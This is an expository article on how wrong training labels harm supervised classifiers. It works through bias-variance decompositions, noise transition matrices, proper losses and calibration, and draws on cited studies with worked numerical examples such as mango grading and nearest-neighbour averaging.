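# Overfitting to noisy training labels: how bias and variance explain the harm

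## Labels, noise and overfitting

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to predict from examples that come with answers. If the example is a photograph, the answer might be the name of the animal in it. The answers are called labels, and the examples with their labels make up the training set. Labels come from paid annotators, search queries or the output of other software, and some of them are wrong. A model flexible enough to reproduce every label in its training set will reproduce the wrong ones too. It then often predicts worse on new examples than a model that fits the training set less closely, a problem called overfitting to label noise.

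The standard account divides the harm from noisy labels into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between a target and the typical model that a training method produces. Variance is how much the models differ when the method runs on different training sets. These definitions are fairly easy to use when the labels are right, but wrong labels make them ambiguous, because "the target" can mean the truth, what annotators tend to write, or what one annotator happened to write in a particular dataset.

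### Training error and test error

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the basic set-up with mangoes. A buyer at the Groningen market wants to tell which mangoes are good from their colour and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The training set records these two numbers for each mango the buyer has already eaten, and whether it was good. A classifier is any rule that turns the two numbers into "good" or "bad", so one can picture it as the region of a square where the rule gives "good".

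The training error is the share of the noted mangoes that the rule gets wrong. The buyer would rather know the share it will get wrong among mangoes nobody has tasted yet. Nobody can compute that number directly, so researchers hold back some labelled examples, the test set, and measure the error on it. The estimate is fair as long as the test examples played no part in training and come from the same source as the future ones.

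A rule that can only draw one straight line through the square may be too simple, in which case it underfits and does badly on both the notes and new fruit. A rule that can draw any shape will always match every note, sometimes by putting a small island around an odd mango. It overfits if it matches every note but makes more mistakes on new fruit than a simpler rule would. Suppose one good mango was recorded as bad by mistake. The straight line makes no exception for it, but the flexible rule draws an island of "bad" around it, and every good mango that later lands on the island is wrongly classified as bad.

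### Three losses

Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A network usually returns a probability for each class. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how poorly a prediction matches its label. Here $q_k$ is the probability the model gives class $k$, $y$ is the label, and $[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

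Squared error adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the label, with the label written as 1 for its own class and 0 for the others:

$$\sum_k \left(q_k - [y = k]\right)^2$$

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class:

$$-\log q_y$$

Classification error is 1 when the model's most probable class differs from the label and 0 when they agree:

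$$\left[\arg\max_k q_k \neq y\right]$$

If a model gives a picture a probability of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog, and the label is "cat", the squared error is 0.08, the cross-entropy is 0.22 (with natural logarithms) and the classification error is 0. If the label is "dog", the three are 1.28, 1.61 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and it grows as the model becomes surer of a class other than the label. A model that gives the labelled class a probability of 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 4.6. Classification error depends only on whether the most probable class matches the label.

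A model's risk is its expected loss on a fresh example. When labels can be wrong, the clean risk is the expected loss against correct labels, and the noisy risk is the expected loss against the labels annotators would record, including their errors. Users care about the clean risk, but practitioners can seldom measure it. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) point out in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* that a validation set (the held-back data for tuning a model) normally has the same noise as the training set, because a clean one would need separate manual labelling.

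### Uncertain labels and wrong labels

Two mangoes can have the same colour and softness, and one can be good and the other bad, without anyone having labelled them wrongly. Suppose that 70% of the mangoes at some point on the square are good. The best possible rule answers "good" there and is wrong 30% of the time, however many mangoes the buyer has eaten. Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach the Bayes error. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, use the term inherent uncertainty for the same quantity at a single input, which is one minus the probability of the most likely class.

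A wrong label is a mistake, such as a good mango recorded as bad. Suppose the buyer mislabels 10% of good mangoes and 10% of bad ones. At the point where 70% of the fruit is good, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% will be recorded as good. Someone who has only the notes cannot tell this apart from accurate notes about fruit that is good 66% of the time. Only outside knowledge, such as a second tasting, can separate labeling mistakes from real variation in the fruit.

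Feng and colleagues write the same calculation for any number of classes:

$$\tilde p(x) = T(x)^{\top} p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the clean conditional, the probability that each class is the correct label given the input $x$, and $\tilde p(x)$ is the noisy conditional, the probability that each class is the recorded label given $x$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the transition matrix $T$ is the probability that an annotator records class $j$ for an example whose correct class is $i$.

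### Patterns of error

Symmetric noise is the simplest pattern. With $K$ classes and an error rate $\delta$, a label stays correct with probability $1-\delta$ and changes to each wrong class with probability $\delta/(K-1)$. With ten classes and a 20% error rate, a picture of a frog keeps the label "frog" 80% of the time and gets each wrong label, such as "truck" or "ship", about 2.2% of the time. Researchers like this pattern because they can add it to a clean dataset at any rate, but papers don't always define the rate the same way. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, drew the replacement from all the classes, including the correct one, so a nominal rate of 20% with ten classes leaves 18% of the labels wrong.

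With class-dependent noise, the chance of each wrong label depends only on the example's correct class. A clerk who files a fifth of all letters as memos, but never misfiles a résumé, produces noise of this kind. An extreme version, pair-flip noise, gives all of a class's mislabeled examples the label of one other class. With ten classes and a 40% error rate, symmetric noise assigns about 4.4% of a class's examples to each wrong class, while pair-flip noise assigns all 40% to one.

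Input-dependent noise varies with the individual example. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) describe a photograph of a dog that loses contrast until only a silhouette is left. "Cat" then becomes a plausible label, though a sharp photograph of the same dog would hardly ever get it. They built test datasets by degrading inputs in this way and having a pool of classifiers label the results. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on these datasets in ways they did not when fallible raters produced errors at a comparable rate. The error rate alone therefore does not determine how hard a noisy dataset is to learn from.

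### How common wrong labels are

The best current estimate of label errors in a major dataset is for ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that remains the most common benchmark in computer vision. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to re-examine all 50,000 validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including the 3.8% of images with no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images fit several labels.

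People can disagree about what counts as an error. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counted 11.1% of labels as wrong using the same annotations after setting aside the unsure cases, and 15.7% using an earlier relabelling. The two relabellings disagree on 14% of the images, which is about as large as the error rate itself. Error rates also differ greatly between datasets. For the test set of CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, Guo estimated that only 0.8% of labels are wrong.

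Both counts concern evaluation data, but overfitting happens on training data, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training set. Larson and Leach (2026) did cover training data in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. They reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages of a standard document-classification benchmark, drawn from litigation against American tobacco companies, and found about 10.5% of the labels erroneous. They found that 3.84% of the pages belong to a different class from the recorded one, and marked another 5.17% as unknown and 1.49% as mixed. The errors are far from symmetric, affecting 1.5% of the pages filed as résumés and 31.3% of those filed as letters, a class that overlaps with memos.

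The same benchmark shows how misleading a noisy test set can be. The best published model agrees with the recorded labels on 98.8% of the test pages. If the test set has about as many errors as the corpus as a whole, that model must be reproducing a wrong label on at least 9% of the pages. Its score estimates the noisy risk, and its clean risk could be much worse.

### Three things a model can be close to

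Suppose a photograph shows a cat, but 20% of labellers would call it a dog, and it is labelled "dog" in the training set. A model's prediction can be close to the clean conditional (certainly a cat), the noisy conditional (0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog), or the observed label (certainly a dog). The table gives the cross-entropy of each prediction, first against the training label and then against the truth.

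| Prediction matches | Cat | Dog | Loss against recorded "dog" | Loss against correct "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conditional | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Noisy conditional | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Observed label | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

On this photograph, the training loss ranks the three predictions in exactly the wrong order. The noisy conditional ranks in the middle, and it still gives the cat the highest probability, so a model that learned it would classify the photograph correctly.

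The observed label is also random, unlike the clean and noisy conditionals. If other annotators labelled the same photographs, this one would get the label "cat" with a probability of 80%, while both conditionals would stay the same. A model that copies the observed labels therefore changes whenever the labels are redrawn.

The data and the model's flexibility determine which of the three a model approaches. Feng and colleagues show that minimising ordinary cross-entropy leads to the noisy conditional in the ideal case of unlimited data. In the opposite case, where a network can fit every example separately and each input appears only once in the training data, it leads to the observed label. This is memorisation, in which the model reproduces a label that it could only have learned from that one training example.

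### Why the harm is hard to predict

Ordinary networks can memorise labels on a large scale. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every training label with a random one, which destroys any relation between picture and label. A version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 random training labels, but scored 9.78% on the test set, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the true labels and the same training settings, it also reached 100% in training, and scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, with about a million random labels from 1,000 classes, a network still got 95.2% of them right in training.

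They also trained networks with only some of the labels corrupted. Test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, so the rise could not be detected from training error.

Fitting wrong labels does not always reduce accuracy in proportion to their number. Large networks routinely fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. Since real training sets contain errors, a perfect fit must often include some wrong labels. The effect of noise also depends on the size of the network. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained networks of many widths on partly corrupted labels and tested them on clean ones. More noise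 raised the peak in test error at intermediate widths. In narrow networks, noise made no significant difference on CIFAR-10 and even lowered the error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The length of training matters too. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) note that networks often learn the clean structure before they memorise the corrupted labels.

The same wrong labels can badly harm one model and barely affect another, even when both have zero training error. The models differ in how far a wrong label's effect extends to nearby inputs, and in how much the predictions there would change if other examples had been mislabeled instead.

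## How wrong labels enter the expected loss

If a training set were infinite and every input appeared repeatedly, each time with a label from a new annotator, any model's average training loss would equal its noisy risk. The best model would not depend on which annotators took part, so variance would play no role. Any remaining harm would have to come from how wrong labels change the target, and it could be calculated exactly.

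### From the clean conditional to the noisy one

For a single class $k$, the formula $\tilde p = T^{\top} p$ adds up every route by which an annotator can arrive at that label:

$$\tilde p_k(x) = \sum_i T_{ik}\, p_i(x)$$

Under symmetric noise at rate $\delta$, class $k$ keeps a share $1-\delta$ of its own probability and gains a share $\delta/(K-1)$ of everything that belongs to the other classes:

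$$\tilde p_k = (1-\delta)\,p_k + \frac{\delta}{K-1}(1-p_k) = s\,p_k + \frac{\delta}{K-1}, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\delta K}{K-1}$$

Symmetric noise multiplies every class probability by the same factor $s$ and then adds the same constant. With ten classes and 20% of labels wrong, $s$ is 0.78 and the constant is 0.022. If a picture is 60% likely to show a frog and 40% likely to show a toad, the noise changes these probabilities to 0.49 and 0.33. The frog's lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16, but the frog is still more likely. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that the noise preserves the order of any two classes as long as $s$ is positive. With $K$ classes, this means an error rate below $(K-1)/K$, or 90% for ten classes.

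### Squared error and cross-entropy

Fix one input and let $\tilde y$ be its recorded label. For each class $k$, the quantity $[\tilde y = k]$ is 1 with probability $\tilde p_k$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $\tilde p_k$ and its variance is $\tilde p_k(1-\tilde p_k)$. To get the expected squared error, write $q_k - [\tilde y = k]$ as $(q_k - \tilde p_k) + (\tilde p_k - [\tilde y = k])$, square it and average over labels. The cross term vanishes because the second bracket averages to zero, which leaves

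$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k \left(q_k - [\tilde y = k]\right)^2 = \sum_k (q_k - \tilde p_k)^2 + \sum_k \tilde p_k(1-\tilde p_k)$$

The last sum does not depend on the model, so training can lower the expected loss only by reducing the distance between $q$ and $\tilde p$. That distance is zero when the model outputs the noisy conditional.

Cross-entropy splits in a similar way:

$$-\sum_k \tilde p_k \log q_k = -\sum_k \tilde p_k \log \tilde p_k + \sum_k \tilde p_k \log\frac{\tilde p_k}{q_k}$$

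The first sum on the right is the entropy of the noisy conditional, which measures how uncertain the recorded label is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the noisy conditional to the prediction. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the best model is again the noisy conditional. Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if only the true probabilities of the labels minimize its expected value. Squared error and cross-entropy are both strictly proper, so when some labels are wrong, minimizing the expected value of either one gives the probabilities of the recorded labels, errors included.

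The table scores three predictions for a picture that certainly shows a frog. There are ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, so the noisy conditional gives "frog" a probability of 0.8. Each prediction divides the probability it doesn't give to "frog" equally among the other nine classes.

| Probability given to "frog" | Clean squared error | Noisy squared error | Clean cross-entropy | Noisy cross-entropy |
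|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.396 | 0.01 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.356 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

The predictions rank in the opposite order in the noisy columns from the clean ones. No model can have a noisy cross-entropy below 0.94 here, because that is the entropy of the noisy conditional. The model that reaches this minimum has a cross-entropy of 0.22 on correct labels, while a perfect model would have zero. Anyone who tunes a model on the cross-entropy of a noisy validation set will therefore prefer giving the true class a probability of 0.8 to giving it 0.99, however much validation data they have.

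### Classification error

Suppose a model has a clean error of $e$. On the share $1-e$ of inputs where it names the correct class, it disagrees with the recorded label whenever the annotator made a mistake, which has probability $\delta$. On the share $e$ where it is wrong, it disagrees unless the annotator happened to make the same mistake, which has probability $\delta/(K-1)$. Adding the two cases gives

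$$\text{noisy error} = (1-e)\,\delta + e\left(1-\frac{\delta}{K-1}\right) = \delta + s\,e$$

With ten classes and 20% noise, a model with a clean error of 5% has a noisy error of 23.9%, and a model with a clean error of 10% has 27.8%. The noise multiplies each model's clean error by $s$ and adds 20 points. This shrinks the differences between models by the factor $s$ but never changes which of two models has the lower error, even if neither is close to the best possible one.

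*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) tested the formula on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise. They trained a network with cross-entropy and plotted its noisy accuracy against its clean accuracy after each pass through the training data. The points fell almost exactly on the predicted line. The derivation assumes that annotators err at the same rate on inputs the model gets wrong as on those it gets right.

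### The right class with the wrong confidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that it is correct on 80% of the inputs where it reports 80%. In the frog example, a model that fits the noisy conditional perfectly is not calibrated, since it reports 80% and is correct every time. Olmin and Lindsten prove that when noise is symmetric at each input, even if its rate varies between inputs, the noisy conditional has the same decision boundaries as the clean one but higher entropy and poor calibration against correct labels. They also trained a small network to separate two classes of points arranged in circles. With 20% of labels flipped, its accuracy on clean test data was 98.4%, compared with 99.2% without noise, but its probabilities were visibly less certain.

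Wrong labels can also make practical classifiers underconfident. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that the mean confidence of models trained on clean labels was 6.6 points above their accuracy. With symmetric noise of 10%, 20% and 40%, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below accuracy. Each noisy figure comes from a single run, and the shift in the target may not explain the whole change, because the training procedure also rescaled the models' probabilities on held-out data with the same kind of errors. The usual summary measure of calibration ignores the direction of the gap, so it barely changed at 10% noise (6.4% against 7.0%), although the models had gone from overconfident to underconfident.

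Anyone who knows the transition matrix $T$ can reverse this harm by subtracting $\delta/(K-1)$ from each probability and dividing by $s$ or, in the general case, by inverting $T$. The corrected losses in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) are based on this idea.

### When the best classifier changes

Lopsided noise can make a model predict the wrong class, not just lower its confidence. Toner and Storkey give the example of annotators who mistake wolves for dogs. If they record 60% of wolves as dogs, a picture that certainly shows a wolf has a noisy conditional of 0.4 for wolf and 0.6 for dog. A model that fits this conditional perfectly classifies every wolf as a dog. It will even score better on a noisy test set than a model that recognises every wolf, because it disagrees with the recorded label on 40% of wolves, while the other model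 disagrees on 60%.

This can happen even when few labels are wrong overall. If wolves are one of ten equally common classes and annotators label the other nine correctly, only 6% of all labels are wrong, but the best model on the noisy labels has a clean error of 10% because it misclassifies every wolf. Symmetric noise at 80% would leave each correct class with a probability of 0.2 and each other class with about 0.09, so the best model would make no mistakes.

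Milder lopsidedness is enough when the input is ambiguous. For two classes, with $p$ the clean probability of class 1, $e_1$ the chance that annotators record class 1 as class 0 and $e_0$ the chance of the reverse, the noisy probability of class 1 is

$$\tilde p = (1-e_0-e_1)\,p + e_0$$

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) uses this relation to recover clean probabilities from noisy ones. The clerk, for example, files a fifth of all letters as memos but never files a memo as a letter. A document that is 60% likely to be a letter therefore has a 48% chance of being filed as one, so the best model on the clerk's files classifies it as a memo. The same happens to every document whose chance of being a letter is between 50% and 62.5%.

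*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) gives exact conditions under which noise leaves the best classifier unchanged. If every input has one certain class, this happens if and only if, at every input, annotators record each class correctly more often than they record it as any other single class. If inputs can be ambiguous in any way, the noise must be symmetric at each input, though its rate may differ from one input to the next. This is because two classes can be almost tied, and any preference among the wrong labels is then enough to change which class is recorded most often, as happened with the clerk.

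Label noise that leaves the best classifier in first place can still reorder the others. Suppose there are two classes, and annotators flip 45% of labels on the blurred half of the pictures and none on the sharp half. Model A errs on 10% of all pictures, all of them sharp. Model B errs on 30%, all of them blurred. The flips alone add 22.5 points to both models' noisy error. Model A's mistakes add another 10 points, but Model B's add only 3, because a flip rate of 45% makes $s$ equal to 0.1. Model B therefore has the lower noisy error, 25.5% against 32.5%, despite making three times as many mistakes. Toner and Storkey prove that only symmetric noise at one uniform rate, below the $(K-1)/K$ threshold, is guaranteed to preserve the order for every set of models and every dataset. In one of their tests with 42% pair-flip noise, choosing the depth of a decision tree by its noisy accuracy gave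 a clean accuracy 18% below the best available.

### When ignoring the noise is optimal

Zhu and colleagues use a quantity they call relative signal strength to answer whether someone with only noisy labels should do anything about the noise. At each input, they take the lead of the most likely class over a rival in the noisy conditional, divide it by the lead in the clean conditional, and keep the smallest ratio over all rivals. For example, if the second of three classes is certain to be correct and the noisy conditional is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the signal strength is 0.3. Under symmetric noise it equals $s$ everywhere. It is zero wherever the noise changes the most likely class.

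Suppose the signal strength exceeds some level $\kappa$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and the training set has $n$ examples. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the excess clean error that any method can guarantee:

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \text{a term proportional to } \frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{n}}$$

They then show almost the same guarantee for the simplest method, which picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the noisy labels. Its excess clean error is at most $\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks at the same rate in $n$, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is. With unlimited data, the bound is $\varepsilon$.

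The share of images whose most likely class changes can be small even when many labels are wrong. In one set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 40% are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely class changes on no more than about 4% of images.

The guarantee covers the worst case for a learner who has only the noisy labels. Someone who also knows that annotators label 60% of wolves as dogs can do much better than the bound. The theorem also assumes that the model family contains the best classifier for the noisy labels, and that training minimises classification error directly. Neural networks are not trained that way, because small parameter changes usually leave classification error unchanged, so the training algorithm has no gradient to follow.

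### Noise tolerance

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, define noise tolerance in a way that also applies to other losses. Minimising a loss is noise-tolerant if, within a given family of models, the model with the lowest clean risk and the model with the lowest noisy risk have the same error rate on correct labels.

Their test for it begins with the noisy risk of an arbitrary loss $L(q, i)$ under symmetric noise. At an input whose correct class is $y$, the expected loss is

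$$(1-\delta)\,L(q,y) + \frac{\delta}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq y} L(q,i) = s\,L(q,y) + \frac{\delta}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L(q,i)$$

Whether label noise changes which model is best depends on the sum of the loss over all classes in the last term. For classification error, this sum is always $K-1$, because a prediction matches exactly one class. The noise then adds a constant $\delta$, as in the formula above, and the best model in any family stays the best. Ghosh and colleagues prove that any loss with a constant sum tolerates symmetric noise at rates below $(K-1)/K$. Mean absolute error also has a constant sum, which made it the starting point for many robust losses.

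For squared error, the sum of the losses over all $K$ labels is $K\sum_k q_k^2 + K - 2$. It is $K-1$ when the model spreads its probability evenly and $2K-2$ when the model is certain. For cross-entropy, the sum is $-\sum_k \log q_k$, which has no upper limit. With either loss, symmetric noise penalizes confident predictions, which causes the underconfidence. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that none of the standard convex losses for two classes has a constant sum.

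Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, describe cross-entropy as lacking noise tolerance. This is compatible with Olmin and Lindsten's proof that cross-entropy preserves accuracy under symmetric noise, because the two statements concern different families of models. If the family contains every possible function, the noisy conditional distribution minimizes cross-entropy, and it gives each input the same most probable class as the clean one. A limited family may not contain the noisy conditional, and then cross-entropy's penalty on confidence can move the decision boundary.

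### Models that cannot match the noisy conditional

To see how much harm wrong labels can do, suppose a model uses two measurements of each fruit, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and predicts that the fruit is good with probability $1/(1+e^{-(a x_1 + b x_2)})$, where $a$ and $b$ are its only parameters. Good fruit occurs at three points, and bad fruit at the same points with both signs reversed. Good fruit always has a positive $x_1$, so a model with $b=0$ and a large $a$ classifies every fruit correctly and has almost no clean loss.

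Flipping 20% of labels at random makes the noisy conditional 0.8 at all three points, and no choice of $a$ and $b$ produces that. The noisy cross-entropy is lowest at $a \approx 1.64$ and $b \approx 2.60$, which give the following probabilities.

| Position of good fruit $(x_1, x_2)$ | Share of good fruit | Noisy conditional | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25% | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 25% | 0.8 | 0.68 |
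| (0.05, −0.05) | 50% | 0.8 | 0.49 |

The best fit calls the most common kind of good fruit bad and the most common kind of bad fruit good. Its clean error is 50%, the same as random guessing, even with unlimited data and symmetric noise. Patrini and colleagues note that this can happen to linear models even when symmetric noise is mild, whereas high-capacity models tolerate essentially any level of such noise if they have enough examples.

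Cheng and Duchi (2026) prove in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* that, for two classes and a linear model, there are always data for which some linear rule is the best of all classifiers, but minimising a standard convex loss on the raw labels gives a rule almost perpendicular to it. For three or more classes, they start from a logistic regression that describes the label probabilities perfectly. They then make the labels uniformly random on a suitably chosen set of inputs, which can be arbitrarily small, and the fitted rule no longer points in the right direction.

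One proposed fix is to collect several labels for each input and train on the majority vote. As the number of votes grows, the label for each input settles on its most common value, and a model that can represent the best rule will learn it even if it cannot represent the label probabilities. This only helps if the most common label is correct. If 60% of annotators call a wolf a dog, collecting more votes makes the majority label more likely to be "dog".

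### What must come from finite samples

A large neural network can closely approximate almost any conditional distribution of noisy labels, so with unlimited data and symmetric noise it would be underconfident but still predict the right classes. If such a network loses accuracy under symmetric noise, the cause must be its finite training set.

Some of that harm affects any learner. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) reviews a classic two-class result by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, in which the number of examples sufficient for a given clean error grows as $1/(1-2\delta)^2$, where $\delta$ is the noise rate. Symmetric noise multiplies the gap between the error rates of a good classifier and a bad one by $1-2\delta$, and halving that gap quadruples the number of examples needed to tell them apart. Compared with clean labels, the sufficient number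 of examples is 2.8 times as large at 20% noise, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%.

The harm from wrong labels also depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR images with symmetric label noise, and its accuracy fell as the noise rose. They also trained a linear classifier on the same noisy labels, using image features that another network, DINOv2, had learned without any labels. The linear classifier's accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with real human labelling errors, it reached 83.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best specialised method in their comparison. Both models had the same target, so a shift in the target cannot explain why noise hurt the ResNet-50 more.

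The same reasoning applies to the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random CIFAR-10 labels. The label noise was symmetric, so it would not change the best classifier until 90% of labels were wrong. The steady rise in test error must therefore have come from fitting a finite set of labels.

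## Squared error: what noise adds to the variance

If Zhang and colleagues had corrupted a different set of CIFAR-10 labels, their networks would have memorised different mistakes and misclassified different test images. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) separates this kind of error from error that appears whatever the training set. It does so for squared error, where the separation takes only a few lines of algebra.

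Suppose the mango buyer now gives each fruit a score for sweetness. Let $f(x)$ be the average score that fruit with colour and softness $x$ would receive. A recorded score is $\tilde y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where the deviation $\varepsilon$ averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. The deviation includes real differences between mangoes with the same colour and softness, as well as scoring mistakes. For two-class labels written as 0 and 1, $f(x)$ is the noisy probability $\tilde p$ of class 1, and $\sigma^2$ is $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$.

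### The decomposition

Let $\hat f_D(x)$ be the prediction of a model trained on the training set $D$. A different set of mangoes would have given a different prediction. The central prediction, $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_D \hat f_D(x)$, is the mean of the predictions over all the training sets the buyer might have collected.

Now fix $x$, draw a fresh label there, and average the squared error over both the fresh label and the training sets. The loss splits as it did for a single model, because the fresh label's deviation averages zero and has nothing to do with the training set:

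$$\mathbb{E}(\tilde y - \hat f_D)^2 = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}_D(f - \hat f_D)^2$$

In the last term, add and subtract $\bar f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_D(f - \hat f_D)^2 = (f - \bar f)^2 + 2\,(f - \bar f)\,\mathbb{E}_D(\bar f - \hat f_D) + \mathbb{E}_D(\bar f - \hat f_D)^2$$

The middle term vanishes because the predictions average to $\bar f$. Putting the two lines together,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(\tilde y - \hat f_D)^2}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar f - f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D(\hat f_D - \bar f)^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

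For example, suppose the average score at some point is 5, the noise variance is 1, and five equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The central prediction is 6, so the squared bias is 1. The predictions have a variance of 2, so the expected loss is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

Bias here means the distance from $f$, the mean of the recorded labels. $f$ equals the mean of the correct labels only if scoring mistakes cancel out on average. Otherwise, a model with no bias relative to $f$ is still biased relative to the mean of the correct labels.

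### Noise enters twice

The first term in the decomposition comes from the test label and is the same for every model. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, describes it as a lower bound on the loss of even the best possible predictions. The variance term does not depend on the test label, but noise in the training labels adds to it by pulling each model towards the mistakes in its own training set.

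If all of $\sigma^2$ came from scoring mistakes, correcting the test scores would lower the measured loss by $\sigma^2$ without changing the model. Correcting the training scores would improve the model by removing the part of its variance that comes from those mistakes.

The size of that part is easy to calculate if the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\,\tilde y_i = \sum_i w_i(x)\,f(x_i) + \sum_i w_i(x)\,\varepsilon_i$$

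The weights may depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, call such predictors linear smoothers. Their examples include nearest-neighbour averaging, least squares, and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Neural networks are generally not linear smoothers, because the influence of one label on the prediction depends on the other labels.

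Keep the training inputs fixed and let annotators label them again. The sum over $f(x_i)$ stays the same, so it is the central prediction. Only the sum over the deviations changes. If the deviations are uncorrelated and all have variance $\sigma^2$, its variance is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i(x)^2$$

The bias does not depend on the noise level. For nearest neighbours, Curth (2024) points out in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that raising $\sigma$ changes the variance but not the bias.

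A prediction that gives four labels a weight of 1/4 each has a noise variance of $\sigma^2/4$, while one that puts all its weight on a single label has a noise variance of $\sigma^2$. The noise variance can also exceed $\sigma^2$. If we draw a straight line through two labels, one at $x=0$ and one at $x=1$, and use it to predict at $x=2$, the prediction is twice the second label minus the first. Its noise variance is $(4+1)\sigma^2 = 5\sigma^2$, even though the weights, 2 and −1, still add up to 1.

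The formula needs correcting when the noise varies with the input or is correlated across examples. Noise often varies with the input, and *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) allows for this by writing the noise variance as $\sigma^2(x)$. The irreducible error at $x$ is then $\sigma^2(x)$, but noise adds $\sum_i w_i(x)^2\sigma^2(x_i)$ to the variance, which depends on the noise at the training inputs. A sharp photograph with a certain label can therefore get a poor prediction because the training photographs that influence it are blurred and have noisy labels. Errors can also be correlated, for instance when one annotator tends to grade soft fruit too low. If every pair of label errors has a correlation of 0.1, the noise variance of an equal-weight average never falls below $0.1\,\sigma^2$, however many labels it includes.

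### Averaging the nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour averaging predicts the mean label of the $k$ training examples whose inputs are closest to $x$. Each label has weight $1/k$, so the squared weights sum to $k \times 1/k^2 = 1/k$ and noise adds $\sigma^2/k$ to the variance of the prediction.

With $k=1$, the prediction copies one noisy label, so its noise variance is $\sigma^2$. Adding the floor, also $\sigma^2$, gives $2\sigma^2$. Carnegie Mellon's lecture notes *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) show that the expected loss approaches this value as the training set grows, and that with $k$ neighbours it approaches $(1+1/k)\,\sigma^2$. In that limit, the loss is 20% above the floor with five neighbours and 5% above it with twenty.

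More data removes the bias in this limit because the nearest neighbours move closer to $x$, but the variance remains because each average still uses a fixed number of noisy labels. To bring both down to zero, $k$ must grow with the training set, but slowly enough that even the farthest of the $k$ neighbours keeps getting closer to $x$. The bias can shrink slowly as data is added. According to the same notes, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour falls as $n^{-1/d}$ for inputs with $d$ measurements, so halving it takes 4 times as much data with two measurements and about 1,000 times as much with ten.

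A classifier's squared error on correct labels shows both effects of noise at once. Suppose class 1 is certainly correct everywhere near $x$, and annotators flip 20% of labels. The recorded labels then have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16, and the average of $k$ neighbours has an expected squared error against the correct label of

$$(1 - 0.8)^2 + \frac{0.16}{k} = 0.04 + \frac{0.16}{k}$$

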